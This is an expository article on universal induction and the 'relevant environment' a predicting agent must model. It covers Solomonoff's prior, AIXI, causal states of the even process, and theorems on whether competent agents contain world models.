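# Which parts of the world a predicting agent must model: the relevant environment in universal induction

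## How a universal predictor represents the world

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a series of observations without knowing in advance what produces them. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), the American founder of algorithmic information theory (the study of how briefly programs can describe things), developed it in the early 1960s. The predictor considers every explanation of its past observations that a computer could carry out, gives shorter explanations more weight, and uses these weights to make its forecast. Writers on the theory call each such explanation an *environment*. The word suggests a place with things in it, which raises the question of how much of the world an environment must contain. The usual answer is that it must contain whatever affects the predictor's future observations, which is called the *relevant environment*. Whether this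 is right depends on the formal definition of an environment, which requires much less than a place with things in it.

### Programs as hypotheses

The predictor receives all its data as an observation sequence, a string of symbols $x_1x_2x_3\dots$ from a fixed alphabet, often just 0 and 1. It uses the symbols so far to assign a probability to each possible next symbol, observes which one arrives, and repeats. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as the extrapolation of one very long sequence, which presumably holds all the information the predictor is to use. Predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven already has this form. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification and curve fitting can be rephrased to fit it.

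The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. A program that prints the observations so far counts as an explanation of them, and what it prints next is its prediction. Simplicity is a matter of length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) := \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

A very short program can print a thousand 9s with a loop, but no program that prints a random thousand-digit number is much shorter than a print instruction followed by all thousand digits. These lengths depend on the choice of $U$, but a program for one machine runs on another if an interpreter precedes it, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length, whatever the string. One could design a machine with a particular long string built in, and the string would have complexity 1 on that machine.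 Rathmanner and Hutter set such machines aside as unnatural, while conceding that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

The universal prior $M$ turns lengths into probabilities:

$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that the output begins with $x$ and may go on. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print $x$ if they lost their last bit. Each program's weight is the chance that coin flips would spell it out, which is 1/1024 for a ten-bit program. $M(x)$ is the chance that a machine fed coin flips instead of a program prints something that starts with $x$.

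Rathmanner and Hutter also reach the formula from plain indifference. Give every program of some large length $L$ the same weight, $2^{-L}$. A shorter program of $n$ bits turns up many times in this list, because there are $2^{L-n}$ ways to pad it out with idle bits, and its copies together weigh $2^{-n}$. The preference for short programs thus falls out of the counting. (It is not quite free of assumptions, since the machine still fixes which programs are short.)

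Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning this prior on the past:

$$M(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \frac{M(x_{1:t})}{M(x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the symbols before the $t$-th, and $x_{1:t}$ for the first $t$. The predicted probability of $x_t$ is the share of the weight of all programs that have printed every symbol correctly so far that belongs to those printing $x_t$ next. A program that prints one wrong symbol is excluded from all later predictions. Some programs print $x$ and then print nothing more, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. That makes $M$ a *semimeasure*, a probability assignment whose total may be less than 1. Normalisation rescales the two predictions so that they add up to 1.

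There is a second way to write the universal prior, and it matters more for the question of what an environment is. Instead of programs that print one fixed string, take probability rules $\nu$, each of which assigns a probability to every string, and average them:

$$\xi(x) := \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

This is a Bayesian mixture, with a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ on each rule. It includes every rule that a program can approximate from below, including semimeasures, and so covers all computable probability distributions. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives both this mixture and the sum over programs and treats them as equal, though strictly they agree up to a constant factor, which a suitable choice of weights removes. A sum over deterministic programs can match a sum over random processes because uncertainty about which deterministic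 world is the real one also produces probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Someone who is 60% confident that the cat is behind the first door is averaging two deterministic worlds, and the average gives a probability of 0.6.

### How fast the predictions improve

Suppose the observations really come from some computable distribution $\mu$, which the predictor does not know. At each step the predictor's probability for a 1 differs from the true one by some amount. Square that difference, add up the squares over all time, and take the average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states Solomonoff's result for the normalised predictor:

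$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities of a 1 at step $t$, given the past, and the bound holds up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound without the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$ because they add the errors for both symbols, which doubles the sum.

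The bound holds because the mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms shows that $\ln\big(\mu(x)/\xi(x)\big)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. The average of this logarithm under $\mu$ is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is a sum of one term per step. Each term is at least twice the expected squared error at that step, so the total expected squared error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

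If the shortest description of $\mu$ takes 1,000 bits, the total squared error over all time stays below about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times. When a program $p$ generates the sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the total number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 times the length of $p$. In a random world, even a predictor that knew $\mu$ would keep making mistakes. Hutter proves that the number of extra mistakes the universal predictor makes grows only as the square root of the number made by the predictor that knows $\mu$. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, notes that the convergence theorem also holds without normalisation, but with a much larger constant.

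Two features of the theorem bear on how much of the world a predictor must represent. First, it concerns only the probabilities of observations, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a predictor can predict well without identifying the true distribution. Second, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the distribution over observations, so the bound is small even for an enormous universe if the observations it produces follow a simple distribution.

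The error bound can shrink further as the predictor sees more of the sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image of about a million bits. The original bound allows errors on the order of a million. After the predictor has seen the image once, the bound on future errors depends on the complexity of $\mu$ given what it has already seen, which is tiny because the rest of the sequence only copies the image.

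However, nobody can compute $M$. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi explains that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, but is itself incomputable.

### What the word "environment" means

Rathmanner and Hutter say that *hypothesis*, *model* and *environment*, which have different meanings in ordinary speech, express essentially one concept in Bayesian learning, at different levels of abstraction. Each specifies a probability distribution over the next observation given the earlier ones. The definition does not require a mechanism behind the distribution, though people tend to picture one. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also uses *environment* in this technical sense, for the true measure $\mu$ that generates the sequence.

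Their two simplest examples are a fair coin and a deck of cards in a known order. The coin is the environment that gives heads and tails probability 0.5 each after every possible history. The deck is the environment that gives probability 1 to whichever card follows the ones already dealt. Neither environment includes the material the coin or cards are made of. Their chess environment likewise consists of only the current position and the rules, and leaves out the table and the room because they don't affect the game.

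Yet the same paper describes universal induction as a search for "the true governing process behind our entire reality". In its coin example a few lines later, "all irrelevant information is discarded" and the environment consists simply of observing coin flips. The term "environment" can therefore refer to all of reality or to just two possible outcomes and a probability.

Part of the tension goes away because it is the experimenter who discards the detail, by deciding to record only *h* or *t*. If the experimenter had filmed the throws instead, the observation sequence would have included the light, the table and the thrower's sleeve, and a predictor would have had to deal with them. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise say elsewhere that every observation is potentially relevant in universal induction, and that even for a particular experiment it can be hard to know in advance what is relevant.

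They also remark that a real coin toss is hardly random. The outcome is nearly determined once the coin leaves the finger, and anyone who knew the throw, the local weather and the thrower's state of mind exactly could calculate it. The information that the coin example discards is therefore irrelevant only when the predictor's observations leave it out, and a predictor with richer observations could use it.

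It is hard to defend the claim that a universal predictor represents the world itself, because the theory only provides a distribution over observation strings, and many different processes can produce the same distribution. If the observations are rich enough, the shortest program for them may well be one that runs the laws of physics. But that program would also have to specify where the observer is in the simulated universe, which takes additional bits. The definition of an environment doesn't guarantee that the program would still be the shortest with those bits included, so expecting it to be rests on an assumption about which programs are short.

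So far the predictor only watches. AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, also acts. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes the step as a change of one principle: in place of computable sequences, the agent now predicts computable environments, which take in an action and return a percept. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, made up of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. Every program $q$ that would return the percepts $e_{1:m}$ in answer to the actions $a_{1:m}$ counts $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and together these programs give the percepts the weight

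$$W(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}) := \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent chooses its actions by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} W(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})\,\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$$

Read from the right, the rule adds up the rewards from now to the last cycle $m$, averages that total over the possible percepts using the weights, and picks the action with the highest average, assuming that later actions will be chosen the same way. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, now defines an environment as a function or probability distribution that gives the next percept from the history and the latest action. It is still a rule about what reaches the agent. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that the scheme takes the boundary between agent and environment for granted.

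### Hypotheses that no observation can separate

If an environment is only a distribution over observations, two very different accounts of the world can make the same predictions at every step. Evidence then never changes the ratio of their probabilities, because both accounts assign the same probability to each observation.

Nothing happens to the ratio between them. Let $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ be two hypotheses with prior weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. By Bayes' theorem, the weight of $\nu_i$ after the observations $x$ is $w_i\,\nu_i(x)/\xi(x)$. Divide one by the other, and the common term $\xi(x)$ cancels:

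$$\frac{P(\nu_1\mid x)}{P(\nu_2\mid x)} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{\nu_1(x)}{\nu_2(x)}$$

If the two hypotheses assign the same probability to every string, the last fraction is always 1, so the odds stay at $w_1/w_2$.

If two programs print the same infinite sequence, each new observation rules out both or neither. Suppose one is 20 bits longer because it also tracks something that never affects the output. Its weight is $2^{-20}$ times that of the shorter program, so the odds against it start at 1,048,576 to 1, and no number of observations changes them.

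Evidence therefore never favors either program over the other, since both make the same predictions. Removing the longer program and giving its weight to the shorter one would leave every forecast unchanged. The odds between them matter only to someone who wants to know which hypothesis is true, and only the prior determines those odds. The prior, however, depends on the reference machine. If a machine had the longer program's extra content built in and needed extra instructions to leave it out, the program with that content would be the shorter one and have more prior weight. The error bound still holds after such a change, with a different constant, but the ranking of hypotheses that make the same predictions may change.

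The result also compares individual programs, but a family of programs can have much more total weight than any one member. Suppose a program reads 20 extra bits, stores them and never uses them. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) ways to fill in those bits. Each version is longer by 20 bits plus the instruction to read and store them, and the 20 bits alone reduce its weight by a factor of 2^20. Adding up the weights of all 2^20 versions cancels that factor, leaving only the reduction due to the instruction. A specific invisible detail can therefore be very improbable even when it is not improbable that some detail of that kind exists.

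The odds between two hypotheses stay fixed for ever only if their predictions agree for ever. If they agree for a million symbols and differ on the next, the odds stay fixed for the first million symbols and then change. The condition is slightly weaker for AIXI, because only the actions the agent takes can test its hypotheses. Two environments that differ only in how they would have responded to other actions therefore keep their odds as well. Both results apply to complete hypotheses, which assign a probability to every string. A partial hypothesis, such as "all ravens are black", fixes only some of those probabilities.

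### Three readings of "relevant"

The relevant environment is usually said to be whatever affects future observations, which can mean at least three things. On the *causal* reading, a part of the world is relevant if changing it would change what the predictor observes. On the *predictive* reading, it is relevant if knowing about it would improve the forecast. On the *descriptive* reading, it is relevant if it appears in the shortest program for the observations. The usual answer is worded causally, the error bound limits forecast errors, and questions about what a universal predictor "believes in" are mostly about the contents of short programs. The three readings pick out much the same things in simple cases such as chess, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

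Something can cause every observation and still be useless for prediction. For example, a lamp lights up or stays dark at each tick of a clock, depending on a new toss of a hidden fair coin, and the predictor sees only the lamp. The coin determines every observation, but the right probability is one half after any history, and no fact about the coin available before the toss improves on that. The number one half may represent the coin in a weak sense, but the predictor would assign the same number if a radioactive source or a noisy wire replaced the coin. By the constant-odds result, no sequence of flashes, however long, could change the predictor's relative odds on these three sources.

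After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints the exact record must contain close to a thousand bits of past results, because random strings have no shorter description. Nearly all of the program is then about the coin, but none of it helps predict the next toss. The universal predictor $M$ still arrives at the right forecast because it combines all the programs that fit the record. Some of these copy their own remaining bits to the output, and for each one that continues with a 1, another of equal length continues with a 0. A program that gives only the probabilities can be very short, since the probability of each result is always one half. How much of the shortest program is about the coin therefore depends on whether it has to produce the record or only the probabilities.

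Things can also help a forecast without affecting what is observed. For example, a second lamp in the next room might share the first lamp's switch and light a moment before it. Knowing the second lamp's state would make the forecast perfect, even though smashing that lamp would change no observation.

A cause can be missing from the shortest program. Suppose a punched tape drives the lamp, and its holes encode the binary digits of $\pi$. The tape causes every flash, but a short program can generate the sequence by computing $\pi$, without representing the tape. If a predictor gives this program most of its weight, seeing the next stretch of tape would barely improve its predictions.

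## A machine with hidden states: what must be remembered to predict it

A lamp driven by fresh coin tosses has no memory, so its predictor needs none. Most sources of observations do have memory, in the form of a hidden internal state that affects what comes next. Past observations then hold clues about future ones, and the predictor has to remember some of them. For a small enough machine, one can work out exactly which clues the predictor must remember.

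### The even process

The machine has two internal states, A and B, and prints one symbol at each step. From A it prints 0 and stays in A, or prints 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always prints 1 and returns to A. The predictor knows these rules and sees the symbols, but never sees the states. A typical stretch of output is 0110011110110. The machine is called the even process because every 1 printed from A is followed by a second 1 from B, so the 1s come in blocks of even length.

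No fixed window of recent symbols is enough to predict the process. Suppose the last 20 symbols were all 1s. A 0 can come next only if the current block of 1s has an even length so far, and that depends on where the block began, which the window doesn't show. A longer window fails in the same way when the block is long enough to fill it. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) notes that no finite Markov chain (a model that forecasts from a fixed number of recent symbols) represents the process, but a machine with two hidden states does.

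Yet the predictor needs very little from all that past. Put two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same class if they give the same probabilities for the whole future:

$$h\sim h' \iff \Pr(\text{future}\mid h)=\Pr(\text{future}\mid h')$$

These classes are the *causal states* of the process. Any 0 leaves the machine in A, and each 1 after that switches the state, so the machine is in A if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even and in B if it is odd. The next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 in A and is always 1 in B. The histories that contain a 0 therefore fall into exactly two causal states, and however long the history, the predictor only needs to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

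The long-run probabilities of the two states follow from the rules. The machine is in B only if it was in A one step earlier and printed a 1, so $\pi_B=\tfrac12\pi_A$. The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives $\pi_A=2/3$ and $\pi_B=1/3$. The memory that a predictor needs is the entropy of the causal states, which *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) defines as the *statistical complexity* of a process:

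$$C=-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13\approx 0.918\text{ bits}$$

This is less than one bit because A is twice as common as B, so a long record of states would compress a little. The remaining randomness is a separate quantity. The next symbol is worth a full bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, and the average is $\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot0=\tfrac23$ bit per symbol. No predictor that sees only the past can get below that. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives both figures. (*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* prints 0.918 for the randomness as well, which is a slip.)

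A sequence looks more random than it is to a predictor with too little memory. If the predictor uses only the fact that two thirds of all symbols are 1s, its uncertainty is 0.918 bits per symbol. Remembering the last symbol reduces this to 0.874, and remembering the last two reduces it to 0.792, still well above the true value of 0.667.

If the predictor joins a machine that has been running for a long time and sees only 1s, it can't tell whether the first 1 it saw opened a block. Its probability for A is 2/3 before any symbol, 1/2 after one 1, and 2/3 after two, and it keeps alternating between these values until a 0 arrives. These two conditions are also causal states, because each gives its own forecast, but the process never returns to them once a 0 arrives. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such states *transient*, as opposed to *recurrent* ones like A and B,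 and relates them to the effort of synchronising with the machine. That effort is slight here, since the chance of 20 symbols without a 0 is 1 in 1,024.

The two thirds of a bit also applies only to prediction. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) points out that anyone with the record on both sides of a single missing symbol can always restore that symbol. If the runs of 1s on either side of the gap are both even, the symbol was a 0, and otherwise it was a 1.

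### An idle coin and a late effect

Now put a coin inside the machine, which it tosses at every step and which never influences the printing or the changes of state. The machine has four internal conditions instead of two (A with heads, A with tails, and the same for B), and a full description of its present condition takes 1.918 bits. Write $s$ for the sequence of states and $c$ for the coin's $n$ results. The probability of the symbols $x_{1:n}$ is then

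$$\sum_{s}\sum_{c}\Pr(x_{1:n},s)\cdot 2^{-n}=\sum_{s}\Pr(x_{1:n},s)$$

because there are $2^n$ possible sequences of tosses, each with weight $2^{-n}$. The coin drops out of the probability of every string, and so out of every forecast. There are still two recurrent causal states.

This also works if the coin is biased, or even if it depends on the machine. Suppose the machine writes something about its own state in a logbook at each step and never reads it. We can sum over the last entry first, because the probabilities of the possible entries add up to 1 whatever the machine has done. We can then sum over the entry before it, and so on back to the first, so the logbook drops out of the calculation as the coin did. A hidden part that never affects the output therefore makes no difference to the observations, however strongly the machine affects it.

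A predictor may also have to remember something that matters only once. Suppose the machine starts in A and keeps a copy of its first symbol. At step 1,000,000 it prints that copy in place of its usual symbol, then continues from A. The histories 000 and 110 both leave the machine in A and give identical forecasts for steps 4 to 999,999, but at step 1,000,000 a 0 is certain after 000 and a 1 is certain after 110. Two histories share a causal state only if they give the same forecast for the whole future, so these two belong to different states from the beginning. The predictor must therefore remember one extra bit until step 1,000,000, although the bit doesn't improve its forecast of any earlier symbol. It must also keep track of the step number, and counting to a million takes 20 bits.

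No test that looks fewer than 999,997 symbols ahead can distinguish the two histories. Someone who estimated the causal states from shorter runs would merge the two histories into one state, and the resulting model would fail only at the last check. Although short-run evidence can show that a component is relevant, it can't establish irrelevance unless something rules out late effects.

The example works because the predictor saw the first symbol. Suppose instead that a coin toss sets a sealed switch before the start, and the machine prints the switch's position at step 1,000,000. The switch affects a future observation, and knowing its position would help the predictor. But no earlier symbol reflects the position, so no causal state before that step records it. The predictor needs to know that the symbol is equally likely to be either value, and it can know nothing more about it in advance.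 On the causal reading of "relevant", the switch is in the relevant environment, even though the predictor has no information about its position to remember.

### The smallest summary that loses nothing

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989, and Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and colleagues later proved the general result. *Computational Mechanics*, their main statement of it, shows that the causal states predict as well as the entire past, that no other summary that does so is smaller, and that the smallest summary is unique. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) expresses the claim that no such summary is smaller as $H[\mathcal S]\le H[\mathcal R]$, where $\mathcal S$ is the causal states, $\mathcal R$ is any other summary that predicts optimally, and $H$ is entropy.

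A summary puts a label on every history. If it gave the same label to two histories whose futures have different probabilities, a predictor that saw only the label would make the same forecast for both and be wrong about at least one. So in a summary that loses nothing, all histories with a given label belong to a single causal state. The label therefore determines the causal state, and its entropy is at least as high as the causal state's. The two entropies are equal only when each causal state has one label, ignoring histories of probability zero, and the summary then differs from the causal states only in the names it uses.

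This result assumes that the predictor knows the true distribution and, in the standard form of the theorem, that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't depend on the date. The million-step machine is not stationary, but one can compare whole futures separately for each date. The result also requires perfect prediction, because a summary can be smaller if small errors are allowed.

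The minimality claim also covers only a restricted class of models. *Divergent Predictive States* states it for models in which the present state and the next symbol together determine the next state. A model that only has to generate output with the right statistics, and whose state need not be inferable from the past, can sometimes have fewer states. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) also allows negative "probabilities" inside the model, which makes it smaller still but leaves its states uninterpretable. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) claims minimality only for classical models. For some processes, even the minimal model has infinitely many causal states.

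Within these limits, the result is strong. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the machine built from the causal states as the "unique optimal predictor of minimal size". The result establishes what a predictor must remember, provided that someone has already specified the process.

### Why a universal predictor keeps everything

Solomonoff induction starts without that knowledge. It conditions the universal prior on the complete observation sequence and never replaces the sequence with a state. This is legitimate because, as Rosas and colleagues prove, the whole history always works as a state. They also call it far from parsimonious and compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget.

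The universal predictor has a good reason to remember the whole history. For a predictor that knows the rules of the even process, the histories 0000 and 0110 are interchangeable, because both leave the machine in state A. A predictor that is still learning the rules needs to distinguish them, because 0000 supports a program that prints only 0s and 0110 refutes it. Causal states discard everything that doesn't bear on the future once the distribution is known, even if it helped to identify the distribution.

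The error bound implies that the difference in forecasts fades as the record grows, but the predictor can never safely discard a symbol. The mixture also contains the machine that repeats its first symbol at step 1,000,000, and others that repeat it at later steps. These machines keep some weight as long as they fit the record, and predicting them requires remembering the first symbol.

The individual hypotheses do contain states. A program that simulates the even process must track whether the block's length is even or odd. Another program may store the same fact in a different form, or simulate the idle coin as well. The predictor averages the forecasts of all these programs and doesn't need to match their internal states. The smallest sufficient state is therefore a property of the process that produces the observations, and we shouldn't expect to find it as a component of the ideal predictor.

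### Agents that act

An agent's observations depend partly on its actions, so its forecasts must be conditional on those actions. Two histories are now equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and colleagues developed this idea in the early 2000s under the name *predictive state representations*. The basic unit is a test, a question about how likely certain observations are if the agent takes certain actions. A state is a list of answers to these questions and doesn't refer to anything hidden.

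The even process has no actions and needs only one test, whether the next symbol will be 0. The probability of a 0 is 1/2 in A, 0 in B, 1/3 in one transient state and 1/4 in the other. This probability captures all the information the history contains about the future. Rosas and colleagues show that the earlier result also holds for acting agents, whose equivalence classes form the smallest predictive model of the relation between actions and outcomes.

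"Every possible sequence of future actions" is a demanding condition, though. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The environment holds a hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss, action 1 leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. Suppose each reading is wrong one time in ten. Every reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, so repeated readings of 1 after a fresh toss raise the odds to 9 to 1, 81 to 1, 729 to 1, and so on for as long as the agent leaves the bit alone. Each of these odds gives a different forecast, so the environment has infinitely many causal states.

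If a simple controller chooses the actions and never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, long runs of readings no longer occur. Baltieri and colleagues find that five causal states then cover everything that can happen, and a sixth marks actions the controller never takes. The environment is the same as before, but the model has to cover fewer futures. An agent's relevant environment therefore depends on whether the model must cover everything the agent could do or only what it will do. AIXI needs the larger version because it compares all available actions before choosing one.

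### When only reward counts

An agent that wants reward has less to predict than one that must forecast all its observations. For example, an agent might watch two independent even-process machines, left and right. At each step it sees a symbol from both and earns 1 point if it correctly guesses the left machine's next symbol. To predict both machines' symbols, it must track both machines, which takes four states. Its reward depends only on the left machine, so two states are enough to predict reward. It needs no memory to choose the best guess, because it can guess 1 every time. In state B the next symbol is certain to be 1, and in state A both guesses are equally good.

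| What the agent has to get right | Recurrent states | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All future symbols | 4 | 1.837 bits |
| Future rewards for any guesses | 2 | 0.918 bits |
| The best guess | 1 | 0 bits |

The result in the last row depends on the point values. If a correct guess of 0 earns 3 points instead of 1, the agent should guess 0 in A and 1 in B, for an average of 4/3 points per step. Always guessing 0 averages 1 point, and always guessing 1 averages 2/3. The left machine's state matters again, although neither machine has changed.

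The standard way to make such a reduction is to merge states that behave alike. Two states may merge if every action gives the same reward probabilities in both and the same probabilities of moving into each merged group. The second condition is needed because two states can give the same reward now but lead to different rewards later. Rosas and colleagues apply this kind of merging, known as *bisimulation*, to outcomes that can include both observations and rewards. If reward is the only outcome, the right-hand machine disappears from the model for the same reason as the idle coin.

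Hutter's *feature reinforcement learning*, which he proposed in 2009, makes the reduction something to learn from data. It searches for a map $\Phi$ that turns the agent's history into a state, $s_t=\Phi(h_t)$, and prefers the map with the lowest cost:

$$\text{Cost}(\Phi)=CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\Phi)$$

$CL$ is a code length in bits. The first term is larger when states are hard to predict from earlier states and actions, the second when the states fail to explain the rewards, and the third when the map is complicated. There is no separate term for the raw observations. A map that also tracked the right-hand machine would make the state sequence longer to encode without explaining any more of the reward, so leaving that machine out gives a shorter total code length. A map that ignored everything would have a state sequence with a very short code, but it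 would leave the rewards unexplained.

An agent that has dropped the right-hand machine from its model can't predict anything about that machine if the points later come to depend on it. AIXI doesn't face this problem, since its environments predict observations as well as rewards.

### What competence at many goals requires

An agent with a single reward may be able to ignore much of its environment, but an agent with many different goals may have to model nearly all of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. At least two actions are available, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. The agent follows a deterministic policy that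 takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another at the next step, or a choice among several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

From the policy alone one can then calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

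$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals: in $n$ tries of action $a$ from state $s$, reach $s'$ at most $k$ times, or reach it more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so as $k$ rises from 0 to $n$, its choice switches near $nP_{ss'}(a)$. The value of $k$ at the switch, divided by $n$, estimates $P_{ss'}(a)$. For a transition with probability 1/2, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 1,001, the estimate's error is at most about 0.024. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.07 at that depth.

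Under the theorem, an agent can still leave much of its environment unmodelled. With the same depth and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound for a transition of probability 0.001 is about 0.0015, so the model may omit that transition. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate, one-step goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. If a state consists of two variables, the agent need not know which one influences the other within a single step. The theorem also establishes only that the policy contains information, not that the agent plans with a model.

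The million-step machine falls outside the theorem as well, because its behaviour changes at a certain time and the theorem requires fixed transition probabilities. Adding the time to the state would fix this, but then no sequence of actions could lead back to an earlier state, which the theorem also requires. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the kind of late effect that short tests miss.

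An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt assumes that the agent is robust to changes in the environment, rather than competent at many goals. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the theorem guarantees causal knowledge only of the part of the world causally upstream of the agent's utility. This would again leave out the right-hand machine in the guessing game.

Full observation is a strong assumption, which the even process already violates. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The bound is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. In the extension to hidden states, the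 goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing, and Cifuentes shows that moving at random is good enough once the agent has placed its bet. If the goals refer only to observations, he notes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to the question of memory by betting on observations. His measure of failure is regret, the share of the achievable success that the agent loses, and he needs it to be low only on average. If an agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a chance at least $\gamma$ away from one half, its average regret is at least

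$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where $q$ is how often the evaluation draws such a merged pair together with a bet that separates it. The even process gives a simple case. The histories 01 and 011 end in the same symbol, but the first leaves the machine in B and the second in A. Bet on whether the next three symbols will either start with 0 or be 110. From A the chance is 3/4, and from B it is zero. An agent that remembers only the last symbol has to bet the same way after both histories. With $\gamma=1/4$ and $q=1$, it loses at least a third of the achievable success. Low regret on such bets therefore forces the agent to remember whether the block is even or odd.

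However, Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish what its goals never test. If no bet extends to step 1,000,000, the agent doesn't need to remember the first symbol.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that competence is uniform. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate $\delta<1$ on some sufficiently deep goal. This casts doubt on whether one can hold $\delta$ fixed while increasing the goal depth $n$ until the model is as accurate as one likes. It doesn't refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which holds the depth fixed and whose proof uses only a small family of goals. Richens and colleagues also offer a partial answer from an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which the average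 error of the recovered model shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ even though the agents failed completely on some goals.

Lu and colleagues would rather certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. Their error bound is

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))$$

At depth 1,001, for a transition of probability 1/2 and a failure rate of 0.01, this bound is about 0.003, compared with 0.022 for the original. At a failure rate of 0.1, it is larger than the original, 0.032 against 0.024, because its second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. The procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so a tester can use it only to confirm that the agent has learned a probability the tester already knows. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly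 concludes that an agent that is good at a limited set of intended outcomes has a model of the actions that serve them and need not model more.

The extreme case is an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much such an agent's policy reveals about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. There are $m^n$ deterministic policies that choose an action from the present state alone. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits about the environment, for any reward function that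 isn't constant. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

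## A camera in a large universe: the cost of locating the observer

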